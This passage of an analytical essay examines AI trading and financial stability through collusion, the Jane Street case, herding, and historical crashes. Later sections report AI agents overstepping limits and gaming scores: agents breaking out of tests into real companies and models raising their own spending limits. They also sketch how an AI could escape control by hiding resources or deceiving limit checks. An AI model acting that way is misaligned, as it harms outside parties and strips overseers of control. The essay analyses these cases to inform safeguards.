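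Goldstein concludes that regulators may have to change their approach, because they rely on evidence of communication or intent that algorithms don't need to produce. His case is strongest for collusion, though even there people are less different from algorithms than he suggests. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in most of the large Nasdaq shares they studied almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The pattern was visible in the prices alone. But the US Justice Department also relied on recorded telephone calls, in which traders pressed one another to keep to the custom, when it brought a case against 24 firms two years later. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the traders had been Q-learning programs, the department would have had only the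 prices as evidence.

The gap is narrower for manipulation. Some US rules also cover recklessness, and a firm that releases a profit-seeking program into a live market without checking for manipulation might be reckless. EU and UK market abuse rules go further. They cover trades that give a misleading signal or hold a price at an artificial level, whatever the trader intended, unless there was a legitimate reason for the trades. A firm that sees its program manipulating prices and leaves it running has formed its own intent.

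Hall would hold the trading manager responsible for whatever the system does, including any harm that results from choosing a complex model over a simple one. This gives firms a reason to test a system alongside other learning systems before using it, because testing it alone would miss collusion between systems. Some firms seem to want clearer rules. According to the newsletter The Deep View, trading firms that Dou did not name were worried about being accused of manipulation they hadn't intended, and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, invited the researchers to a seminar.

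### The Jane Street order

India's market regulator, SEBI, has tried to judge a large trader mainly by its trades. In an interim order of 3 July 2025, it accused Jane Street of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares on days when options on it expired. The market for these options was far larger than that for the shares, so a trader could use a relatively small sum to move the index and profit from a much larger bet on options.

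SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024. That morning, Jane Street bought about $525 million of the banks' shares and futures, which according to SEBI supported the index. At the same time, it built an options position equivalent to a bet of about $3.9 billion that the index would fall. Later that day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. Jane Street lost around $7 million on those trades and made around $88 million on the options.

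Jane Street rejects the accusation and says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage. When options and shares imply different prices for the index, an arbitrageur buys the cheaper side and sells the more expensive one. This is legal and useful, and it can involve buying shares while betting against the index. SEBI counters that the options position was more than seven times as large as the share purchases, so most of it was a bet that the index would fall. SEBI also saw no economic reason, apart from the effect on the index, to buy so many shares and sell them at a loss within hours.

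The size of the mismatch is fairly strong evidence against simple arbitrage, but it doesn't settle whether Jane Street moved the index on purpose. A large trader may want a big options position for other reasons and move share prices as a side effect. However, SEBI could point to a warning about such trading that India's National Stock Exchange gave the firm in February 2025, and SEBI says the trading continued in May.

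SEBI's interim order barred Jane Street from the Indian market and required it to hand over about $570 million of allegedly unlawful gains. SEBI issued the order before a full hearing, so its findings are allegations. Jane Street placed the money in escrow, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month. In September 2025 Jane Street took the case to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, complaining that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence.

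SEBI built its case from orders, positions and profits across two linked markets, so it could have built the same case if every order had come from a program that nobody had read. It needed data from both markets, because in the shares alone it would have seen a trader losing money. The code would matter more to the defence, because a firm that says it was doing arbitrage can support this by showing that its program compared the two prices and traded on the difference. If the program had taught itself to trade this way, the firm might not know whether it was doing arbitrage.

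## Many trading systems that react alike

SEBI could trace one firm's effect on an index through that firm's orders. Central banks tend to worry more about price falls that no single firm causes, in which hundreds of separate trading systems sell the same assets in the same hour, each behaving as its owner intended. Such herding, where many traders take the same side at the same time, doesn't require them to collude or even know about each other.

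AI adds the possibility of a model monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same few AI models and so share their errors and reactions. Herding is among the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets, according to the International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) takes that report as its starting point.

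### How falling prices force sales

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million, so it holds $500 million of shares at a leverage of five to one. Its program keeps the leverage at five. If the shares fall by 2% to $490 million, the fund's own money shrinks to $90 million and leverage rises to 5.4. To get back to five, the program sells $40 million of shares.

That sale pushes the price down slightly, which matters little if only one fund follows the rule. But other funds may hold the same shares and follow it too. Suppose every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 1%. The table shows each round of selling after the first 2% fall, until the selling stops.

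| Shares held by funds with this rule | Total fall in price | Share of their own money the funds lose |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion (one fund) | 2.0% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 2.5% | 12% |
| $10 billion | 3.2% | 15% |
| $20 billion | 6.5% | 29% |
| $30 billion | 14% | 55% |

In a real market, bargain hunters would start buying at some point, and the price wouldn't respond so evenly to each sale. But the funds in every row run the same program. A reviewer who read one fund's code would find a sensible rule for limiting debt, and she couldn't tell from the code which row the fund was in.

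Other cautious rules have the same effect. The program that sizes its positions in inverse proportion to the square of volatility sells three quarters of them when volatility doubles, and a stop-loss order triggers a sale when the price drops to a set level.

### August 2007

Something like this happened to quantitative hedge funds in August 2007. These funds used computer models to pick hundreds of shares to own and hundreds to sell short, so that general market moves would roughly cancel out. On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, many of them lost heavily, although the overall market moved relatively little. The losses continued on Thursday, but prices reversed on Friday and made up much of them.

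*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. One Renaissance fund was down 8.7%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so the funds' models had underestimated the risk.

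Khandani and Lo think somebody sold one or more large portfolios in a hurry, perhaps to meet margin calls after losses on mortgage debt. Funds with similar models held many of the same shares, so they lost money too. They cut their positions, which pushed prices further and left them with less to gain from Friday's recovery. The recovery is the best evidence for this account, because prices would probably have stayed where they were if the models' forecasts had simply been wrong. Khandani and Lo blame the sudden sale more than a breakdown of any specific algorithm.

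In a later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to locate two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and another on the morning of 6 August. They also found signs that market makers withdrew money from 8 August, when sellers most needed buyers. This evidence is indirect because the funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo had to simulate portfolios that might resemble the funds' own, and they warn readers to be sceptical.

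In 2007 they also assumed that people at the affected firms already had the answer, but in the later paper they thought that even those people might not have known what was happening beyond their own firms. The funds' staff had written their own code and presumably understood it, but they lacked information about how many others held the same shares.

### Why AI-written code may increase likeness

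The funds of 2007 overlapped because their designers had used similar methods. AI could produce the same overlap more easily. When a person asks a coding agent for a program that trades on news, the agent makes many decisions for her, such as which news sources to read, how to size a position and when to cut a loss. If thousands of people ask the same model, many of them may get programs that make similar decisions.

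In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* (April 2026), Darri Eythorsson, a computational hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded before, describes one example. He told Claude Code what he wanted in plain language, and it wrote a system of 50 modules that connects to three exchanges, reads news and social media, uses a language model to estimate probabilities, and trades around the clock without supervision. The system bets on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Eythorsson says he reviewed and directed the work, but six days is a short time to review that much code.

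His account is good evidence that almost anyone can now build such a system, but he reports no profits or losses, so we can't tell from it whether the system trades well.

Eythorsson also writes that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on the prediction market Polymarket are reportedly bots, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. He credits the analytics platform LayerHub, which used data from the news site CoinDesk. These figures are second-hand and should carry little weight. One person can open many wallets, and the record of a trade doesn't show what kind of program placed it. A bot that exploits price differences between two sites doesn't need a language model. Eythorsson gives no data for his claim that virtually all these systems use the same few models, although he cites a survey in which 71% of regular users of coding agents used Claude Code.

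Eythorsson's most useful point is that central banks survey regulated firms, so their results miss individuals such as a hydrologist with a laptop. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a firmer number. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026. If each held $10,000, together they would hold $1.5 billion, which is tiny compared with the roughly $1 trillion of US shares traded each day. But it would be more than enough to disrupt a small company's shares if many of the agents chose the same company. Eythorsson goes too far when he says that a bot trading $10,000 adds to the danger in the same way as one trading $10 million, since the larger one can sell a thousand times as much.

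Using the same model doesn't guarantee the same program. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model identical input ten times, it almost never wrote the same code twice. But programs that differ in every line can still buy and sell together. Suppose N traders of equal size make errors with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them. For the purpose of averaging out errors, they are worth only

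N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent traders. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand traders are worth about five. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which by this formula implies a correlation of nearly 0.7.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general mathematical setting. If every agent depends on the same model, adding more agents doesn't remove the risk that a fault in that model poses to the whole group. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows how the risk would work but doesn't estimate how large the risk is.

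Traders have a reason to differ from one another, because those who all do the same thing compete away their own profits unless they learn to collude. This happened to the many small AI traders in the model in *The Limits of AI Trading*. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England, however, has warned of a monoculture in which the financial incentive to use a different model disappears. The events of 2007 give his warning some support. As competition reduced their profits, the quantitative funds borrowed more to keep up the returns that investors expected, according to Khandani and Lo. Crowding therefore made the funds more fragile before it drove any of them out.

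### What experiments have found

Experiments have reached different conclusions about whether AI investors make panics more likely, partly because they test different kinds of AI and partly because they use different definitions of herding.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a simulated mutual fund. If enough investors leave, the fund fails and those who stayed may get nothing. When the fund's "fundamentals" (the health of its investments) are very strong, it can survive even if everybody leaves, so nobody has a good reason to go.

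The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Each time the fund fails, a program lowers its estimate of the value of staying invested, until it chooses the small but certain return from redeeming. The Q-learning speculators in the collusion studies profited from much the same mistake, but here everyone loses.

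Language models never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. They were less predictable in the middle range, where each investor does best by matching the others, whether they stay or leave. Identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals, the models' beliefs became more similar and they chose the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to such information.

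Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated an experiment done years earlier with 32 financial professionals. Traders buy or sell an asset that may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee call it herding when a trader ignores her own signal and follows the crowd.

The language models hardly ever followed the crowd. In the version where following others can be profitable, they traded rationally on their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions, and the models never did. In the simpler version, the models sometimes ignored their signals too, but then they traded against the crowd.

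This was because the models mostly failed to consider what the earlier trades revealed, not because they were wise. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A model with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. Given what the earlier buyers probably knew, the asset was worth 83, so the model should have bought it. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to make the most profitable decisions, the models followed the crowd in 47% of cases, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would have good reason to give such instructions.

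The models were also several generations old and not consistently rational. The share of rational decisions fell from 99% to 51% when a red signal meant good news and a green one meant bad news.

Each agent in Hansen and Lee's experiment received its own signal. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same headline in the same minute. Agents that trust their own signals 97% of the time will resist the crowd if those signals differ, but they will mostly trade the same way if they all get the same signal. The study is therefore decent evidence that language models don't imitate other traders much, but it provides little evidence about monoculture, which Hansen and Lee deliberately left aside. Wang and Saxena mention work by Ross and colleagues that tested something closer to a common signal. Language models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and the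 more capable models acted more alike.

### When simulated agents read the same news

In their own study, Wang and Saxena reviewed published designs for trading agents and simulated a market. The designs are academic prototypes, but people copy them. The most widely used has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks.

None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer, which took more than four minutes per decision in one design. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. An AI did most of the reading, in three separate runs for each design, supplemented by automatic searches and a further check wherever the runs disagreed. The seven programs contain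 no code for sending orders, so somebody who connects one to a broker could still add limits, and the broker will have its own.

Wang and Saxena measured how three current language models holding 300 shares in a company react to a false report that it is under investigation. Two always sold and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. The researchers then put agents with these reactions into a simulated market for one stock priced at $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes.

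With 100 agents following DeepSeek's reactions, the false report caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. That rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and 100% with 300. Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, half the 120,000 that the same market could absorb over ten minutes with a fall of just 2.6%. The agents caused a larger fall because they all sold within four minutes.

The models differed more when there was no news and only the price fell. DeepSeek's agents sold once they were losing money, and 400 of them deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. When they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached about 36%. Agents based on OpenAI's model did not trade on price changes alone and did not deepen the crash. Mixing all three models reduced the extra fall in the 2010-style crash but did nothing to prevent the crash after the false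 report, because all three sold on bad news. Using several AI suppliers therefore helps only where their models react differently.

Crashes were less common when agents ran on different schedules. When each followed its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%.

The simulation also shows that a protective rule can cause the feedback it is meant to prevent. When each agent had a stop-loss that sold everything it held after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. When a limit instead stopped a losing agent from trading but let it keep its shares, the agents did not deepen the 2010-style crash.

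The number of agents needed to crash the price depends on the invented market, which is about as thin as the market for a little-traded share. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. To cause such a crash, though, those accounts would all have to hold the same share, react alike and sell everything at once. The study also didn't compare the agents with human traders. People and older programs can also sell heavily on false news. In 2000, long before language models, a fake press release cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

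The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in *Project Logos* (2026). Language models will act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. The project aims to learn what makes their decisions more or less alike, especially under stress. According to its poster, the project will produce a proof of concept and a report. The BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

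### Telling likeness from dominance

A single formula can compare the two dangers. Let H be the sum of the squares of every trader's share of the money in a market, so that a trader with half of it contributes 0.25. Let ρ be the average correlation between the orders of any two traders. If every trader's orders vary equally in proportion to its size, the variance of all their orders together, as a fraction of what it would be if everyone moved as one, is

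H + ρ(1 − H)

Suppose one trader has 23% of the market, about Citadel Securities' share of US stock trading, and the rest belongs to thousands of small traders who act independently. H is then about 0.05. If the market had only small traders, a correlation ρ of just 0.05 between them would produce the same swings. Similarity between traders can be dangerous at levels that nobody would notice when comparing two firms. The formula leaves out what a dominant trader might do on purpose, such as manipulating a price. It also treats ρ as fixed, but correlation can be low for years and jump in a crisis, because rules like the stop-loss do nothing until prices fall.

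A regulator would therefore need trading records from crashes that identify each trader. If one firm's sales account for most of the net selling in several crashes, dominance is the more urgent problem. If the largest seller accounts for a few percent and hundreds of others sold the same assets within minutes, the more urgent problem is that traders react alike. Even with good records, people may still dispute the cause, as they did after the May 2010 crash, because other traders might have acted differently without the large order.

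Showing that AI caused the similarity would be harder, because traders who read the same bad news may sell together for good reasons. Outages of AI services offer one test. Hansen and Lee mention a study by Cheng and colleagues that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on it enough to affect trading. If the orders of many small accounts became less alike whenever a popular model was offline, the model would be a likely cause. It would also be a likely cause if thousands of accounts changed which shares they favoured on the day its provider released a new version.

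Reading each firm's code would reveal little about either danger. A firm's size shows in its positions. To find firms that trade alike, a regulator would have to compare many programs, and might still miss the likeness. In 2007 the firms' secret programs had led them to similar holdings. When a language model makes the decisions, the code may only send it the news and carry out its answer. A regulator who read the code would find a few specific things, such as a stop-loss at the same 3% in hundreds of programs, or the absence of any limit outside the model.

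A regulator could learn more by giving every firm the same hour of invented prices and news and comparing the orders their systems would send. The firms wouldn't have to share their code. A simple version of this test, asking each fund which shares it would sell after losing a tenth of its money, might have revealed the overlap before August 2007.

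## How bad the damage could be

A crash in prices does little lasting harm if it ends quickly and leaves nobody with a loss. Accenture's shares lost almost all their value in 2010, but they recovered a minute later and the company carried on as before. Whether a trading program's mistake hurts anyone besides its owner depends on what else fails afterwards.

| Harm | What has to fail for it to happen | Can people undo it? |
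|---|---|---|
| The firm loses its own money | The firm's limits on orders and losses | Rarely, but its owners took the risk |
| Lenders and trading partners lose money | The firm's capital and the margin it has put up | Partly, through a rescue or the courts |
| Wrong prices misdirect investment | Correction by other traders, for months | The prices, yes; a factory that nobody built, no |
| A clearing house or bank fails | Its reserves, then any rescue | Only at great cost |
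| People lose jobs and pensions | The supply of credit, then the government's response | Slowly and incompletely |
| People permanently lose control of money or infrastructure | Every means of freezing accounts and shutting systems down | No |

### When a firm can't pay for its mistake

Knight's shareholders bore the loss from its mistake in 2012, and the company met its obligations to everyone else. Within days, investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company.

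The severity of the damage depends on how the loss compares with the firm's own capital. Suppose a firm has $1 billion of capital and its program builds up $20 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 4%, the firm loses $800 million and its owners bear all of it. If they fall by 8%, the firm loses $1.6 billion, and its lenders and trading partners may have to absorb the $600 million that exceeds its capital.

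This happened in 2021 to the banks that had financed Archegos, a heavily indebted investment firm. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, writes that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest to react. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura lost $2.87 billion, together about 18 times as much as Knight. Both banks survived these losses, although Credit Suisse collapsed two years later after further trouble.

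A large loss doesn't always spread beyond the firm that takes it. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026 but kept trading, because it had earned far more earlier in the year.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose team included two Nobel laureates, bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. These bets earned little on each dollar invested, so the fund borrowed heavily. By the end of 1997 it had about $30 of debt for every $1 of its own money, and a fall of just over 3% in the value of its holdings would have wiped out that money.

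In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on its debt, and investors worldwide rushed into safer assets. Almost all the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow grew wider. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, write that the fund lost 44% of its value that month. At its earlier level of debt, a fall of about 1.4% in its holdings would have caused this loss and left the fund with almost $54 of debt for every $1 of its own money.

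LTCM contacted the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 18 September. The bank's officials knew the fund was in trouble, but they understood how large and widespread its positions were only when they inspected them. They feared that everyone who had dealt with LTCM would sell at once, which could damage the wider economy. On 23 September, 14 banks and brokers agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve contributed no money. The new owners had LTCM sell most of its positions gradually, and they had their money back by the end of 1999. This suggests that the danger came more from having to sell quickly than from the assets themselves.

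Rescuing LTCM would cost roughly $7 billion at today's prices, less than half of what Jane Street lost in a month. But LTCM was more dangerous because it owed so much to so many firms.

LTCM's partners understood their own models, so reading code wouldn't have helped much. Its lenders needed to know what it owed to everyone else. They also needed time, and the five days between the first call and the agreement were barely enough. The firms couldn't commit to a plan on the first evening, and a separate offer from a group led by Warren Buffett fell through over legal problems. A program that built up similar positions and losses in an hour would leave no time for such negotiations.

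LTCM's failure would not necessarily have been a disaster. Systemic risk is the danger that the failure of one firm or market brings down much of the financial system. In a report on the rescue, the US Congressional Research Service notes that economists disagree about the nature of this risk and even about whether it exists.

### How losses reach companies and households

Share prices influence which companies can afford to grow. A company that wants to raise $100 million has to sell 5 million new shares at $20 each, or 10 million at $10. If a faulty program halves the price for a minute, the company can wait, but if the price stays too low for a year, it may give up on a planned factory. The price would stay low that long only if other investors passed up a bargain for months. They might if the company is small and few of them study it, or if learning programs collude to trade less on their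 information.

A clearing house has several layers of protection, but one trader's losses can use up some of them. In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts, couldn't cover his losses. Nasdaq's clearing house had to take more than €100 million, roughly two thirds of the total, from a fund that all its members had paid into. The members had to refill the fund within days. The clearing house survived, but it might not have if several large members had been unable to pay at the same time.

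A bank can fail before it has lost much money, because its depositors may leave as soon as they hear that it lent to a failing trader. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that a bank run could unfold in minutes if customers' AI agents move money as soon as they detect a sign of trouble or a better interest rate elsewhere. The experts Crosman consulted for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) think this is unlikely any time soon, because of technical hurdles and because most depositors rarely move their money.

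The harm reaches jobs when people and companies can no longer borrow. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, lived in Michigan during the 2008 financial crisis and describes how it spread there in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* (2025). After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a fund that had promised to repay investors $1 a share could no longer do so. Investors then pulled out of similar funds, which stopped buying the short-term debt that car finance companies relied on. As a result, fewer people could get car loans, and car sales collapsed. Unemployment in Michigan passed 14% in 2009, compared with a national peak of 10%.

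Cook also says that foreclosures in Michigan more than tripled and house prices fell by 33% between 2006 and 2010. Some of that must have happened before Lehman failed, so the failure can't explain all of it. But her account shows that several things have to go wrong before a trading loss leads to a lost job. If the funds had kept their promise, or if another buyer had taken the car companies' debt, the harm might have stopped there.

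Pensions can suffer more directly. Many UK pension funds had borrowed to hold more government bonds, and when bond prices fell sharply in autumn 2022, they had to sell bonds to meet margin calls. These sales pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds. Hall cites that intervention as an example of how the authorities counter forces that amplify a shock.

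The largest of these losses come from debt and overpriced assets. In July 2026 the Bank of England considered a sharp fall in AI companies' shares. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* reports that such a fall could reduce UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points. In an economy of about £3 trillion, that is roughly £65 billion, well over a hundred times Knight's loss. A faulty trading program might set off the fall, but it would not be the main cause of the damage.

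### Danielsson and the central banks

Danielsson lists "a runaway algorithm or a trading outage" among the non-systemic consequences of AI, alongside fraud, bias and threats to privacy. He thinks economists should look for the weaknesses that turn a trigger into a crisis, because a list of possible triggers doesn't explain how a crisis would spread. He also thinks the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock. He gives the example of a cyber attack, which would be a costly nuisance on a calm day but would have made the crisis worse on 1 October 2008, just after Lehman failed.

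He does worry about AI in general, and expects it to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. He argues that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care only about survival on the remaining day. When a shock hits, each firm has to decide whether to hold its assets or sell. Holding is right if the shock is mild, but if it is severe, the firms that sell first lose least, as Archegos's lenders found. An AI system can make this decision much faster than a person, and other systems may treat its selling as a reason to sell too. If it decides to hold or buy, it calms the market.

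Barr goes further than Danielsson on trading. In November 2026 he said that some AI trading strategies might cause "significant market volatility or even systemic risk", according to CNA. His reasons include herding by traders who use similar models, and the risk that AI systems might learn to collude and manipulate markets. TNOnline's *Fed* reports that he also expects heavily indebted hedge funds to have to sell quickly when prices fall. He was discussing a fall in AI shares, but these funds would have to sell regardless of what caused the fall.

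The Bank of England's concerns have less to do with any single trader. In its November report, the Bank says that more capable agents make cyber attacks and operational failures a greater threat, and that firms' reliance on the same technology and suppliers ties them more closely together. It also worries about hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies, because their forced sales in a severe crisis could hurt the banks that lend to them. The Bank had recent evidence that sales by indebted hedge funds had helped push up French government borrowing costs, though the trouble had hardly spread to other markets.

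Both central banks also worry that the use of agents will grow. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, said in June that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter.

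Concerns about AI in finance go beyond trading. CNA reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. They cited cyber attacks, complicated financing and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices.

Danielsson is probably right about one faulty program on an ordinary day, since Knight's failure didn't cause a crisis. But his argument about timing applies to trading programs as well as to cyber attacks. Suppose a serious runaway happens once every five years, and markets are under severe stress on one day in 50. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 250 years. But programs are more likely to fail in conditions nobody tested. If a runaway is 20 times as likely on a day of stress, about 29% of runaways will happen on such days, or about one every 17 years. These figures are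 invented, but they show why a fault that appears only in a crash deserves more attention than its rarity suggests. Reading the code also helps most with faults of this kind.

### What people can still undo

People can reverse some market losses after the fact, unlike the damage from an explosion at a chemical plant. When someone trades US shares, the money and shares normally don't change hands until the next business day. Before then, an exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices, as exchanges did with more than 20,000 trades in May 2010. Authorities can also close an exchange for days, as they did in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and banks or courts can freeze accounts.

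Cancelling a trade can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose an investor buys 1,000 shares at $4 in the middle of a crash and sells them at $10 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the investor has sold shares she doesn't own and has to buy them back. If the price has risen to $20 by then, she loses $10,000.

Money is much harder to recover after it has left an account. Payments between banks are usually final once they go through, so the sender needs the recipient's consent or a court order to get the money back. By then the recipient may have spent it or sent it abroad.

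Some markets also have no central operator. On a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange, a program matches the traders and a network of computers records each trade, so no company can cancel one. The companies behind some digital dollars can still freeze them, and in 2016 most users of the Ethereum network agreed to rewrite its records to undo a large theft, but it took them weeks to agree.

Nagaraj and Lee make this point mathematically. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far the harm spreads. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of an error that costs each affected firm $1 million, and the error reaches 50 firms, the expected harm is $50,000. They then prove that monitoring and reversal can't protect against irreversible harm, so only prevention helps. The proof assumes that review can't catch the irreversible action in time, so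 it gives little help in deciding which actions are irreversible. But it does support limiting a program's ability to send money away more strictly than its ability to trade.

Danielsson writes that if an attack disables the payment system during a crisis, a central bank may be unable to get emergency money to the banks that need it. Banks may also take a late payment as a sign that the sender is bankrupt, and stop lending to it.

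### From trading profits to lasting power

In the catastrophic version of the scenario, an AI trader uses its profits to gain power that people can't take back. It would have to earn a great deal of money, gain the use of that money, buy computing power, labour or influence that its owners don't control, and keep what it bought when people try to stop it. It would also have to go beyond its task.

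Earning enough money may not be the hardest part. The earlier estimate of about $12 billion a year for one very successful trader is far too little to control the economy, but it would buy a lot of computing power. Danielsson says running a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably billions. An AI that could manage with a smaller, freely available model would need much less.

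The money would belong to the trading firm, though, and permission to trade isn't permission to make payments. Some evidence suggests that this barrier can be weak. BTC-Echo's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten AI models were able to raise their own digital wallet spending limits without a person's consent. Infobae reports that, according to Barr, AI agents are already attempting transactions in customers' accounts at large banks, and the banks can't verify that the customers agreed. He named no banks and gave no figures, and some of these agents may be doing what the customers asked.

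AI agents can already buy computing power. BTC-Echo cites a count of more than 138 million payments by AI systems through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models. They are evidence that a program can pay for its own computing without a person approving each purchase, but not that it could make a purchase as large as a data centre.

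There is no comparable evidence that an AI has used trading profits to hire people or gain political influence. An AI could probably hire freelancers, since many never meet their clients. Larger purchases would involve contracts, tax questions and identity checks, and would give people more chances to notice the AI.

Keeping what it bought would be even harder for an AI trader, because banks can freeze accounts and cloud companies can turn off rented machines. The AI would have to hide some of its resources or make people too dependent on it to shut it down. No AI system is publicly known to have done either after getting rich by trading.

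The probability of the whole chain is very hard to estimate. If each of the five steps has a 1 in 5 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 1 in 3,125. If each has a 1 in 2 chance, it is 1 in 32. The later steps may be more likely than they look, because an AI that can do the earlier ones is probably very capable.

### What agents did outside their tests

The best evidence on whether AI agents stay within their task comes from two sets of incidents that became public in July 2026, neither of which involved a trading system.

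In the first, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, without the filters that normally block such work. The agents left the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Danielsson calls it the first known case in which AI carried out a real attack without a person directing it. He says the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them. According to METR's report of August 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

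Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that people had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software published by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are strong evidence that agents with a narrow goal can cause harm far outside their task, and that many agents may do so together. The reported interest in the scoring is especially worrying for a trading firm, because an agent that games its profit target, as one in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its score, might also cause harm beyond the firm's own computers.

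These incidents are weaker evidence for the catastrophic version. The agents had orders to attack something, which a trading agent wouldn't have, and in Anthropic's case the faulty set-up may have made real targets look like part of the exercise. The published accounts describe agents trying to do well on a test, not trying to make money or to keep power afterwards.

A trading AI might gain lasting power through permissions its owners give it, without breaking into anything. If more computing power brings in more profit, a firm has a good reason to let the system rent computers by itself. The firm may later let it sign contracts and pay suppliers, since waiting for a person costs money. Each permission could be sensible and easy to withdraw when the firm grants it. But after a few years, most of the firm's income might depend on the system, and the managers might be unwilling to shut it down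 even if they still could.

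## Controls inside the trading firm

Managers may be reluctant to shut down a system once it is profitable, so they can decide beforehand how much it may do. A limit of 500 shares per order works the same way whether the program has ten lines or a million, and whether or not anyone has read them. To set the limit, the firm has to work out how many shares it can afford to buy by mistake, which is much easier than working out what a million lines of code will do.

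This works only if the program can't change the limit. A program might overwrite it, as nine of ten AI models raised their own wallet spending limits in the test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. It might also give the check false information. If the check values an order by multiplying the number of shares by a price the program supplies, the program could enter ten cents for a $10 share, and a $500,000 order would pass as a $5,000 one. The check should run on a separate computer with its own source of prices, and neither the trading program nor the agent that writes its code should have the passwords.

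Researchers recommend much the same controls for AI agents in general. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes permission gates and automatic checks at the point where an agent acts, and tools that give it as few permissions as possible. The paper lists agents that change themselves as an open problem.

### From the program to the exchange

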